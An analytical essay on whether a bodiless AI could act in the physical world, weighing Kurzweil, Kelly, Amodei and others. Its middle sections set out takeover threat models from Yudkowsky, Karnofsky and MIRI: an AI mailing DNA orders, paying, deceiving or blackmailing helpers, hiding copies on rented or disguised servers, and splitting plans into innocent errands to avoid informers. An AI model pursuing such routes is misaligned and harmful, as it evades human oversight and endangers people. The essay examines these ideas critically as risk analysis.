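Kurzweil did not think intelligence was always enough. He imagined asking a hundred people from a shopping mall to improve human intelligence. They would not get far, he wrote, and would probably struggle to build a simple computer. A hundred scientists and engineers with the right training would do better. He used this example to explain why a machine of ordinary human ability would not set off runaway progress at once, and he put the explosive growth in the mid-2040s. He treated missing skill and knowledge as obstacles but did not mention missing equipment,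 although the engineers would also need a chip factory.

The second claim also affects how much danger one expects. Kurzweil wrote that people could at least try to manage nanotechnology, but that superintelligence "innately cannot be controlled". That follows easily if intelligence gets past every obstacle, including a locked door or a disconnected cable. If it gets past only some of them, the danger depends heavily on which channels and machines people connect it to.

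### The assemblers that did not arrive

Kurzweil asked whether strong AI or full nanotechnology would come first, and compared them to the chicken and the egg because each could help produce the other. Strong AI could finish designing nanotechnology's assemblers, while nanotechnology could supply faster computers and tiny robots to scan a working brain, so that engineers could copy the methods of human thought. He expected nanotechnology to arrive first, around 2025, and strong AI to follow around 2029.

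As of 2026, nobody has built such an assembler. Researchers can move single atoms with a special microscope, as IBM did decades ago to spell out its name, and fold strands of DNA into chosen shapes, but neither technique comes close to a general-purpose machine that makes products to order and copies itself. Kurzweil's predictions about AI have fared much better. Whether any system already counts as strong AI depends on how broadly it has to exceed humans, but Claude, which Levent Alpöge used to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is clearly further along than assemblers are.

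So the order has reversed, and AI did not need the help Kurzweil expected. Language models run on chips made by an improved version of the ordinary process, and they get their skill mainly from training on human writing, without any detailed brain scan. This counts against his account of how strong AI would come about, although his date for it may still prove right.

The reversal matters more for the argument about bodies. On Kurzweil's timetable, strong AI would have appeared in a world that already had machines for turning information into objects, so it could have acted simply by sending a design to an assembler. On the actual timetable, AI has to begin with the people, robots and factories that exist. It would also have to solve most of the problems of nanotechnology instead of the last few. The second claim therefore requires much more of AI than it did in 2005, when Kurzweil could reasonably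 treat it as a small step.

Some of the problems may come from physical limits that better design can't overcome. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that assemblers of this kind could never work. He said that because their fingers would be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space where a chemical reaction takes place and too sticky to let go of the atoms they had moved. If Smalley was right, no amount of intelligence would produce such a machine.

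Kurzweil pointed to life as proof that building with molecules is possible. Cells contain ribosomes, which make proteins by adding one amino acid at a time, following instructions copied from DNA. This is a good answer to the claim that no machine can build with molecules, but it does not show that a machine could build a computer or a steel-hard robot the same way, because ribosomes work in water and make only proteins. A superhuman AI might still achieve its goals another way, such as by designing new proteins or microbes, but people or machines would have to make and test them.

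### Physical skill and the cerebellum

Kurzweil's third claim, that physical skill is part of intelligence, changes what the other two mean. If it is true, an AI that cannot control a hand is to that extent less intelligent, and one that exceeds us in intelligence must be able to control a hand well. It is then partly true by definition that a superhuman AI could manage physical tasks, so we can't use that statement to draw conclusions about current systems, which can be superhuman at mathematics but unable to do laundry. Someone who accepts the definition should conclude that these systems are not yet strong AI.

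The definition is still reasonable. Much of what we call physical ability is information processing. Two people with equally strong arms can differ enormously in how well they play the piano, mostly because of differences in their brains. This kind of skill could exist as software, and if one robot learned to fold a shirt, its makers could copy the skill to a thousand others with similar arms. But a pianist without a piano has the skill but can't make music, so Kurzweil cannot use this claim about ability to show that physical presence doesn't matter.

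His evidence was that the cerebellum contains more than half of our neurons. This is correct, and even an understatement. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported counts from the brains of four men. They dissolved the tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, counted the nuclei in samples, and used a stain to identify those from neurons. The average brain had about 86 billion neurons, of which about 69 billion, or 80 per cent, were in the cerebellum.

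That share is less impressive than it sounds. The cerebellum has only about a tenth of the brain's mass, because most of its neurons are very small cells with few connections. Neuron counts also don't reliably show how intelligent a species is. An elephant is not three times as intelligent as a person, yet Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found in 2014 that an African elephant's brain had about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as ours. Nearly 98 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, perhaps partly because an elephant has a trunk to control.

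People born without a cerebellum provide a more direct test. *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu and colleagues, 2015) describes a 24-year-old woman who went to a hospital in China with dizziness and nausea. Scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not spoken intelligibly until she was six or walked unaided until she was seven, and her walk was still unsteady. Yu and colleagues judged her mental impairment mild and her problems with movement mild to moderate.

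If four-fifths of our neurons were fundamental to intelligence, we would expect her to have been far worse off. She was missing nearly all of those neurons and could still talk, understand and walk. Other parts of her brain had probably taken over some of the cerebellum's work as she grew up, so her case does not show that the cerebellum is unimportant. Damage to an adult's cerebellum can also disturb planning and language, which suggests that it does more than coordinate muscles. Kurzweil's number was right, but it is weak evidence that physical skill is fundamental to intelligence, and Moravec's paradox is probably better evidence.

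### Molly's diary and virtual bodies

Six years before the passage about strong AI, Kurzweil wrote a chapter section called "The importance of having a body". It begins with the diary of Molly, an imaginary reader who argues with him throughout *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Molly worries about muffins, a tight dress and a bump on her toe, and enjoys a hug from a former boyfriend. Kurzweil asks how many of the entries would make sense if she had no body. He mentions Hubert Dreyfus's view that human-level intelligence is impossible without a body, and says that anyone who moves a human mind to a computer had better provide one, because "a disembodied mind will quickly get depressed."

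Kurzweil's remark about depression does not contradict what he wrote in 2005. Like Kelly's doubt about sanity, it concerns a human mind, and a program would not necessarily share the weakness. Even a depressed mind may still be able to hire a builder. The same chapter also contains an early form of his later view, where he says that people will choose the first bodies for intelligent machines and the machines will later choose their own.

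Kurzweil also has a very broad idea of a body. In an invented conversation in *The Singularity Is Near*, Sigmund Freud objects that AIs have no bodies, and Kurzweil answers that they will have both physical and virtual ones. He argues that a virtual body is as real as a physical one in every way that matters. When someone touches his arm, his brain receives only signals sent from the nerve endings up the spinal cord. If a computer sent the same signals, he could not tell the difference. He adds that nobody thinks a voice on the telephone is unreal.

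The argument is fairly convincing about experience. If a mind needs a body to feel at home or to learn what touch is like, identical signals should do just as well. The argument does not work for action, because a simulated hand cannot move anything outside the computer. A telephone call can affect the world because it carries a real voice to a real listener, who can then act.

### The wager with Mitch Kapor

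In 2002 Kurzweil made a bet about bodies and knowledge with Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange written messages with a computer and with people and try to tell which is which.

Kurzweil (2002) set out demanding rules for the test in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. The candidates may lie about their lives, and the computer more or less has to in order to pass as human.

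Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, based much of his case on the body. He argued that people learn what things look, smell and feel like through experience, and that book learning builds on this. Most of this knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down and nobody could state all of it. Kurzweil planned to educate his machine by having it read a library. Kapor replied that the books would not contain the knowledge it needed, so a clever judge could expose it by asking about ordinary human experience. He accepted that a computer might get a perfect score on a school aptitude test or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because those mostly test the recall of facts.

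Kurzweil called this Kapor's most compelling argument and largely agreed with it. *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”* (2002) says machines will also have bodies, "in both real and virtual reality". An AI with a body could learn by dealing with people directly and watching huge numbers of them interact online. He also thought a machine would have to be cleverer than a person to win, since an invented life story is harder to defend than a real one.

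In 2002 Kurzweil answered the objection that machines lack bodies by promising that they would have them. Language models suggest that he conceded more than he needed to. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge exchange messages with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then pick the human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular kind of young person, and 36 per cent of the time without those instructions. The model had no body of any kind and had learned mainly from text.

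The experiment does not settle the bet, whose deadline is still three years away. The conversations lasted only five minutes and many of the judges made small talk, whereas Kapor had in mind a "smart judge bent on exposing" the machine, who would have two hours to ask how it feels to carry a full cup up a dark staircase. The large effect of the instructions also suggests that the judges were responding partly to style. Still, the experiment is some evidence against Kapor. Besides predicting that a machine would fail after two hours, he found it hard even to imagine a successful impersonation by something without human experiences, and a good five-minute impersonation is now easy to produce.

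The outcome of the bet will provide little evidence about whether an AI can act, because the Turing test takes place entirely in writing and a machine could pass it without being able to pick up an object. Kurzweil uses the test as his measure of human-level intelligence, but he also counts physical skill as a fundamental part of intelligence, so by his own definition the test leaves out something important.

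The test does measure one ability that would be useful to an AI without a body. KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006) is the transcript of a debate at MIT that Rodney Brooks moderated. In it, Kurzweil said that a machine good only at theorems and investments would fail the test. It would also have to master human emotion, which he described as the most intelligent thing we do. A machine that can be funny and sympathetic for two hours probably has a good chance of persuading someone to do a job for it.

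In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept 2029 as the date for AI to pass the Turing test. He now expected tiny robots to link our brains to computers in the 2030s, rather than in the 2020s as he had predicted in 2005. He listed memory for context, common sense and social interaction as the main things AI still lacked. He did not list physical skill, which fits the written test better than it fits his claim about the cerebellum.

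### A company that builds bodies

In 2018 Kurzweil and Harry Kloor, a scientist and film producer, founded a company called Beyond Imagination to make humanoid robots. This seems strange at first, because if intelligence will create its own body, Kurzweil has little reason to build one for it.

Beyond Imagination finished its first robot, Beomni, in January 2021 and showed it to the public a year later, according to Built In's *Beyond Imagination Introduces All-Purpose Robot Beomni*. People could control the early robot remotely. The company announced that Beomni would serve drinks at a dinner, and that guests at a conference across the country in Beverly Hills would use it to pick up objects and shake hands.

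In a later press release about a manufacturing partnership, Beyond Imagination set a much larger goal of 10,000 robots in five years. The robots would run on the company's own AI and start with work around operating theatres. Kurzweil also predicted that billions of humanoid robots would come to market within 20 years.

It is hard to tell how much money Beyond Imagination has. The company raised $4.2 million in 2018 and 2019 and was valued at $25 million before its latest round, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Futurist Ray Kurzweil’s Humanoid Robotics Startup Eyes a $500M Valuation*. In May 2025, Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Ray Kurzweil's humanoid robot startup in talks for $100 million investment* that the company said Gauntlet Ventures alone would invest $100 million at a $500 million valuation. The data company Preqin lists the money as raised that month. But *Gauntlet Ventures*,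 an undated page from Castle Placement, a firm that finds investors, describes Gauntlet as still trying to raise $110 million to invest in Beyond Imagination. If that page is later than the announcement, Gauntlet had promised money it did not yet have. There is not enough evidence to treat the $100 million as paid or the $500 million valuation as established.

Founding the company is consistent with the 2005 view. Kurzweil said that strong AI would be able to get itself a body, and in 2018 there was no strong AI. He also never said that bodies were useless, and a robot that can do a nurse's or a factory worker's job would be worth a lot of money whatever one thinks about minds. The company does suggest that he expected people to do much of the work of giving AI a body. That process is more ordinary than an AI getting a body by itself, and it depends on investors, factories and customers.

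Beomni's early demonstrations give some support to Kurzweil's first claim. If a person in Beverly Hills can use the robot to pick something up, its arms and hands are good enough for that task, and it lacks only a program that can do what the person does. For such tasks, the central concern is intelligence, in the broad sense that includes physical skill. But the kind of intelligence found in chatbots may not supply that skill. Reuters noted in the same report that advances in language AI had not necessarily helped machines understand the physical world, and that companies were spending enormous sums to collect data on real movements.

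## The case that a mind without a body can act through people and machines

Kurzweil claimed that intelligence will find a way to influence the world, but he didn't explain most of the steps between making a plan and getting somebody or something to carry it out. The one route he described in detail needed assemblers, which nobody has built. Other writers have tried to fill in the steps using what already exists, such as couriers, bank accounts and people looking for work.

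### Ordering by post

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, described a way for an AI to act through people and machines before Kurzweil published his claim. In June 1999 a member of a mailing list objected that an AI might rewrite its own software quickly but would still have to wait for faster hardware. Yudkowsky (1999) answered that it could email a DNA sequence to a supplier, send the DNA to a machine that makes proteins, and get a result in about a week.

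Proteins suit the plan because a chain made from a given DNA sequence folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Someone who knew which sequence folds into which shape could design a microscopic machine as text and have others make it. In Yudkowsky's version, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI pays or persuades a person who doesn't know who the customer is to combine the deliveries. The result is a crude machine that builds better ones. This plan offers a possible answer to the question of who would make the first assembler, which Kurzweil never explained.

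Critics used to reply that even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how proteins fold. Yudkowsky notes that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of natural proteins well. Still, a machine that builds other machines would need many parts that work together, and predicting the shape of one part falls far short of designing the whole. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a 2022 essay that takes the dangers of AI seriously, adds that molecular biology is finicky, so the person doing the mixing would need some experience, and that companies that make DNA screen their orders.

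The scenario combines the ordinary claim that a customer whom nobody has met can get things made and delivered with the extraordinary claim that those things would be working, self-copying machines. Whether a mind needs a body to act depends only on the ordinary claim, which is true. The extraordinary one affects how much such a mind could do, and readers who find it absurd may wrongly dismiss both. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* expresses a similar doubt about using "magical" technologies to answer people who point out that computers have no arms or legs.

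### Human-level minds in large numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the case without assuming any extraordinary technology. In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, he assumes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and nothing more. He argues that the danger comes from the number of copies of such an AI.

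Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training a human-level system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. The computing used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each, a number equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

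The copies could earn money from trading or research and use it to rent more computers and run more copies. They could use promises, deception or threats to win over human allies, who could buy property and equipment for them. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would be right to worry about them even though they could not come here.

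The number of copies is less certain than this arithmetic suggests. Nintil points out that a computer has to hold a model in memory to run it at a reasonable speed. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took up 350 gigabytes. The 1,024 chips that supposedly trained it had 32 gigabytes each, so together they could hold about 90 copies. But that count probably understates how much work the chips could do, since one copy can handle many conversations at once.

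Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects fewer copies than Karnofsky does, but much faster ones. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats his earlier definition of "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks. It can use every channel open to a person working remotely, including ordering materials and directing people. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory it could design new ones for itself. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times human speed, three million copies would do as much thinking as Karnofsky's 300 million.

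A population that size would probably find it harder to get rich than Karnofsky implies. Traders make much of their profit at the expense of other traders, and 300 million new programmers would drive down the price of programming. They might still earn a great deal in total, but we can't estimate that total by multiplying one well-paid person's salary by 300 million.

Karnofsky accepts that people could unplug the servers and that this would hinder the AIs. He thinks they would get around it by having human allies rent premises and computers under their own names, or by making a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work. He assumes that the AIs would work together against people, because he wanted to ask whether they could win before asking whether they would try. If only some AIs worked against people, people could use the rest to look for the hidden servers.

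### The premises

These arguments share four premises, which need neither nanotechnology nor hundreds of millions of copies:

1. Much of the world takes orders through networks.
2. People do things for others because of pay, persuasion or belief.
3. People are connecting more and more machines to networks.
4. A capable mind can find these routes and combine them.

If all four are true, a capable mind with an aim and an internet connection can change the physical world without a body of its own.

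Much of the world can be directed over networks. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) lists things anyone can do without being physically present, such as trading shares, hiring freelancers, making phone calls and renting computers. But these options depend on the present economy. Nintil remarks that an AI in a small data centre in the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and that one in seventeenth-century London might also be severely constrained. Much of the power this argument attributes to an AI therefore comes from what people have built around it.

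The web developer Maciej Cegłowski doubted that an AI could get people to do what it wanted. In *Superintelligence* (2016), he asked how the almost completely paralysed physicist Stephen Hawking would get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking was far more intelligent than the cat, but he couldn't talk it into the carrier, and an AI on a server would also have to talk others into things. People still find the example persuasive, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated it in June.

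MIRI replied that an AI with a cat to move could hire someone to move it, as anyone else would. People are also much easier than cats to influence with words alone, because they respond to reasons and money. This seems right, and Hawking got a great deal done through other people. Cegłowski also worried that a mind far more intelligent than ours might understand us no better than we understand cats. That worry is easier to dismiss now than it was in 2016, because language models learn from human writing and can pass for human in short conversations.

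Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, give more examples in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI could get its users to help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or simply by asking. Crime bosses have run their organizations from prison. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model that flattered its users, many of them demanded it back, although it had not been trying to gather supporters. This is good evidence that people can become attached to a program, but weaker evidence that they would take risks for one, because complaining to a company carries little risk.

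Yudkowsky and Soares think companies might willingly put an AI in charge of fleets of robots, so it may not have to seize them. They also think that today's robots are held back more by poor software than by poor hardware. If so, a sufficiently capable AI could do more with the same robots than their owners can, and the later such an AI arrives, the more robots there will be for it to use.

But the owners of the most dangerous machines often deliberately keep them off the internet, as Nintil says of nuclear power station controls. This protection is imperfect, because malicious programs can reach an isolated computer on a USB drive. In 2010 one such program, Stuxnet, made Iranian uranium centrifuges tear themselves apart. People wrote Stuxnet, so it is little evidence of what an AI could write, but it shows that software can destroy heavy equipment. An attacker may still need somebody careless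 enough to plug in the drive.

There is less evidence that a capable mind can find these routes and combine them. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the belief that an AI is stuck in a box to "a failure of imagination", since people do not picture it being even as resourceful as they would be in its place. That is a fair reply to someone who can't think of any route, but a long plan is more demanding because every step has to work. If a plan has ten steps and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of working, the plan has about a 35 per cent chance of success. If the AI can retry each failed step once, with the same odds, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. The plan's success therefore depends heavily on whether the AI can fail at a step without anyone stopping it.

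### The dictator who never fights

*Memetic Judo #2*, an essay for readers who see no danger in an AI without a body, credits the German novelist Karl von Wendt with the reply that if an AI could not change the world much without a body, neither could a dictator. Dictators cannot invade another country alone, so they order other people to drive the tanks. Amodei calls the lack of a body the "best possible counterargument" to his own fears, and part of his answer is similar. He points out that people already do plenty of things for someone they have never met. He adds that AIs could take over existing robots such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research, or pay large numbers of people.

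The comparison refutes the claim that a mind can do no more than its own body can, but it does not show that an AI would have anything like a dictator's power. A dictator has an army, a police force and a treasury, which depend on habits of obedience that took years to establish. A soldier obeys partly because he expects other soldiers to obey and knows that deserters are punished. An AI with an internet connection starts with none of this. Even the crime boss in prison usually built his organisation before his arrest, and his associates outside can still threaten people.

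Hitler's career shows how much a dictator's rise can depend on circumstances. Nintil describes how he joined a small party, attracted members with his speeches and became its leader. Not just anyone could have done this, but his opponents could also have stopped him. His agenda also grew out of a national humiliation that many Germans already felt. Nintil argues that no amount of persuasion would have convinced them that paperclips were the only thing worth making. Writers on AI often use paperclips as an example of a goal that nobody shares.

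An AI with an unpopular goal could hide it, and Nintil concedes that Hitler might have gained power on his original programme and then switched to making paperclips. An AI also would not need a nation's loyalty to get most things done. A courier will deliver a parcel without sharing the sender's aims, so in most of what these arguments describe, an AI is more like a customer than a dictator. Customers depend on institutions such as banks and courts, but those already exist and serve strangers every day. An AI would still need a person or a company to sign contracts that a court will enforce, as Andon Labs does for the agent that hired its shop workers.

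### The limits of borrowed hands

Hired people can refuse, and persuasion may not help much with those who are unwilling. Nintil points out that advertisers have had strong financial reasons to find every way of influencing people, yet an advertisement rarely sells a product to someone who wasn't already close to wanting it. Nintil still says ordinary persuasion and bribery would be enough to make an AI dangerous. Both points can be true, because an AI looking for helpers can ask thousands of people and needs only the few who agree.

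The more people an AI asks for help, the more likely it is that someone will notice the plan and report it. If a plan needs a hundred helpers, and each independently has a one per cent chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63 per cent. An AI could lower the risk by dividing the work into innocent-looking errands, as in Yudkowsky's scenario. But this secrecy tends to make errors more likely, because helpers who don't know what they are making are less able to spot a mistake. A builder given only a list of measurements will fit a steel door that he might have questioned if he had known the room was a nursery. An AI that cannot inspect the work itself may not find out about a mistake until something fails.

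These limits would not hinder an AI with a legal aim and a patient owner, which can explain what it wants, check photographs and pay for repairs. They matter most for the conclusion that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky care about, that AIs could overpower everyone. A plan to do that would have to work despite refusals, errors and informers, while people still controlled most of the weapons and kept the AI's servers running. Perhaps a capable enough AI could do this, but the four premises show only that it could have some influence.

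An AI that acts through people and machines also has to wait for them. In a book chapter, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person and estimated that it would wait about a week for its first results. That would give the AI the equivalent of about 19,000 years to think, and Yudkowsky suggests that it might use the time to come up with a faster method. Until it does, its parcels take as long to arrive as anyone else's. Amodei allows for such delays in his definition of powerful AI, where he writes that the response time of the physical world may limit it.

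## The case that thinking cannot replace physical work

An AI that knows what it needs may still have to wait a week for a parcel. Nobody yet knows what would stop people ageing, and finding out will take experiments that last much longer than a delivery. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 blog post, Kelly argues that people who expect a superhuman AI to transform the world overnight overlook the need for such experiments.

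### Thoughts but not results

Kelly argues against Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. Both expected a Singularity, a period when self-improving machines drive progress so fast that nobody can imagine what comes after. Kelly supposes that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says that "not much" would happen the next day. He quotes a version of the mail-order plan and objects that it rests on "a confusion between intelligence and work", a mistake he calls thinkism.

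He argues that nobody could work out how a cell ages just by reading every published paper and thinking, or turn the results of past experiments into a working fusion reactor in a day. He also says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, a machine that smashes them together.

The collider example shows the logic best. Thinking can show which theories fit the results so far, but if two theories fit them equally well and disagree only about an experiment that nobody has done, somebody has to do the experiment to decide between them. Ageing is a less clear case. No person has read all the research on it, so the answers to some open questions may already be scattered through it, though Kelly assumes they aren't.

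Many experiments also run on what Kelly calls calendar time. A trial of a drug to prevent strokes has to last until enough of the patients not taking it have had strokes. A faster mind can analyse the results sooner but can't shorten the wait for them.

Simulations could replace a lot of physical experiments, but not the ones that show whether to trust the simulation. In a 2017 essay, Kelly argued that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and that a complete simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body does. This is probably true, but leaving things out is often harmless. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring almost everything about the moon except its mass and motion. But researchers have to know what to ignore, and for a cell, they can only learn that by comparing simulations with real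 cells.

Kelly's best-known line, that without experiments an intelligence can have "thoughts but not results", is too broad. A proof is a result, and Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis needed no laboratory. Kelly's examples all come from sciences that study things outside the mind. He also applies the argument to AI, saying that inventing better minds takes data and trial and error as well as intelligence. That seems right, but many AI experiments consist of running a program, and faster computers can shorten those, though they can't shorten the life of a cell.

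Kelly concludes that useful AIs "have to be embodied in the world". This is a much weaker claim than the view that a mind must grow out of a body. His AI has to run experiments, build prototypes and fail, and it could do all three through a laboratory that takes instructions by email. He therefore doesn't dispute that a mind without a body can act through other people, but he denies that it could skip the slow work of experimenting and building prototypes.

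Kelly nonetheless sees nothing in physics or in our minds that rules out a machine as smart as we are, and probably a smarter one, possibly well before 2045. He expects it to speed up science and ask questions no human would ask. His advice that readers "can relax" is therefore hard to justify. If an AI cured ageing in twenty years instead of two days, he would be right about thinkism, but the world would still have changed enormously.

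### Fewer and better experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, divides the dispute into two questions: how much data a mind needs to reach a conclusion, and how quickly it can get that data.

On the first point, it argues that people often have everything they need for a discovery and still fail to make it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight with people aboard was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody saw a cell through one until the seventeenth century. These cases are fairly good evidence that cleverer people could have made some discoveries much earlier. They would still have had to build the balloon, and several early versions would probably have torn or caught fire.

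Another example is a portrait of Napoleon reduced to 42 pixels, which about half the people in one study recognised. The essay uses this to argue that a good judgement can need surprisingly little information. But those people already knew what Napoleon looked like, and someone who had never seen a picture of him could not have learned it from 42 pixels. An AI that has read everything might likewise learn a lot from one new experiment if earlier researchers had done the groundwork. It would have no such advantage on a question that nobody had studied.

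*Think Twice* proposes making experiments faster and smaller, running many at once, and choosing better ones. It describes a laboratory robot that runs 1,536 chemical tests at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. It also suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand.

How much time this saves depends on how many experiments have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose each experiment takes a month. A thousand in a row would take about 83 years, but with enough laboratories they could all be done in one month if none depended on another's result. If the AI needs only ten, but each depends on the one before, they will take ten months no matter how many laboratories it hires. Choosing experiments better can reduce how many must be done in sequence, and better instruments may shorten some of them, but many biological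 processes will still take just as long.

*Think Twice* also points to the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all appeared within six years, and guesses that innovation ran three or four times faster than before. This somewhat overstates the case, because Britain had working radar stations before the war and a German jet had already flown. The atomic bomb also supports Kelly's argument, because physicists worked out the basic principle fairly quickly, but the United States spent most of the project's money on huge plants to produce uranium and plutonium.

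The essay accepts that models will need physical tests, so it disagrees with Kelly mostly about how many. It makes a good argument in reply that doctors may not need to understand how cells age if they can repair the damage faster than it builds up. People vaccinated against smallpox long before anyone understood the immune system. However, somebody would still have to check that the treated patients lived longer.

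### What extra intelligence is worth

Kelly and his critic argue about whether intelligence is enough. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks instead how much extra output a little more intelligence produces when other inputs stay the same. Economists call this the marginal return to intelligence. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, an AI company with too few laboratories might gain little from more ideas.

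Inputs other than thinking can strongly limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, and researchers spend six of them thinking and four waiting for results. An AI that thought infinitely fast but did not shorten the waiting would still take four years, which is only two and a half times faster. To finish ten times faster, it would also have to cut the waiting to one year.

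Amodei lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves. The first is the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals, machinery and people. Another is missing data, which he illustrates with Kelly's example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too few results to choose between them.

He also lists complexity, because some systems magnify small errors until prediction becomes impossible. If an error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days. His last two limits are human constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials, and the laws of physics, which forbid travel faster than light and set a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.

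Amodei differs from Kelly mainly in thinking that most of these limits can be overcome with time, and that only the laws of physics stay fixed. Smarter physicists might help build a bigger collider sooner. Biologists with AI might invent tests on cells in a dish that replace slow tests on animals. The AI could direct the experiments as a professor directs graduate students, so it would not need a body for any of this.

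Amodei guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. In his view, more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and a small number of researchers make most of these discoveries. Some could have come earlier. CRISPR, a method of editing genes, uses part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about this part since the 1980s, but according to Amodei it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could be used to edit genes in general.

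That example probably overstates what intelligence alone could have done. In 2005, researchers noticed that parts of the CRISPR sequences matched viral DNA, which they could do only because others had sequenced the viruses. In 2007, scientists at a company that makes yoghurt cultures showed by experiment that the system protects bacteria from infection. It was 2012 before biochemists showed that they could direct its parts to cut chosen DNA. A cleverer scientist might have taken these steps much faster, but would still have needed the experiments.

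Amodei makes a stronger point about clinical trials, which he argues are often slow because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with half the effect needs about four times as many patients. An AI that designed much better drugs could therefore shorten trials without making patients' bodies respond any faster. The first mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them within nine months. But a better drug doesn't shorten a trial much when the benefit takes decades to appear. Amodei admits that scientists might double the human lifespan within the ten years he considers and not yet know they had done so.

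Dario Amodei is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others and some will fail. A contributor to *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei's answer is that still smarter AI would bring smaller and smaller gains. This is convincing for waiting for cells to grow, but less so for choosing experiments, since nobody knows how much better than the best human scientist an AI could be. His numbers are guesses, as he acknowledges, and he runs a company that sells AI.

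### Capability and power

A treatment that works still has to reach patients. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, place the main delay at this stage, between AI gaining an ability and that ability having an effect. They compare AI to electricity and expect its economic effects to take decades, even if the technology keeps improving rapidly. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came later, after owners rearranged their factories around a small motor for each machine.

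The 2025 essay describes four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and finally organisations and laws change to fit. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, whose draft Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed, contrasts learning in a computer with learning in the world. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, needed about three hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any person in history. Self-driving cars took around twenty years because a driving mistake may kill someone, so they could not safely learn by failing repeatedly as AlphaZero did.

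Products can also fail in ways that tests did not predict. A tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Many people can also use a product without using it much. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, so these figures are better evidence that counting users can mislead than that AI is spreading slowly now.

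Second Thoughts suggests that new firms built around AI might avoid these delays and drive out slower ones. The café that Andon Labs opened with an AI agent in charge, for example, had no established practices to change. New firms could displace old ones quickly where a business needs little more than premises and staff, but this is harder to imagine for hospitals or airlines, which need licences and a safety record.

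Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence, the ability to think, from power, the ability to make things happen. Modern people control their surroundings far more than their distant ancestors did, although their genes are nearly the same. Power can therefore grow without any change in the brain, though better brains might still add to it. The example also fits poorly with the guide, which attributes the special character of human intelligence to our mastery of tools. By that standard, modern people are also more intelligent than their ancestors.

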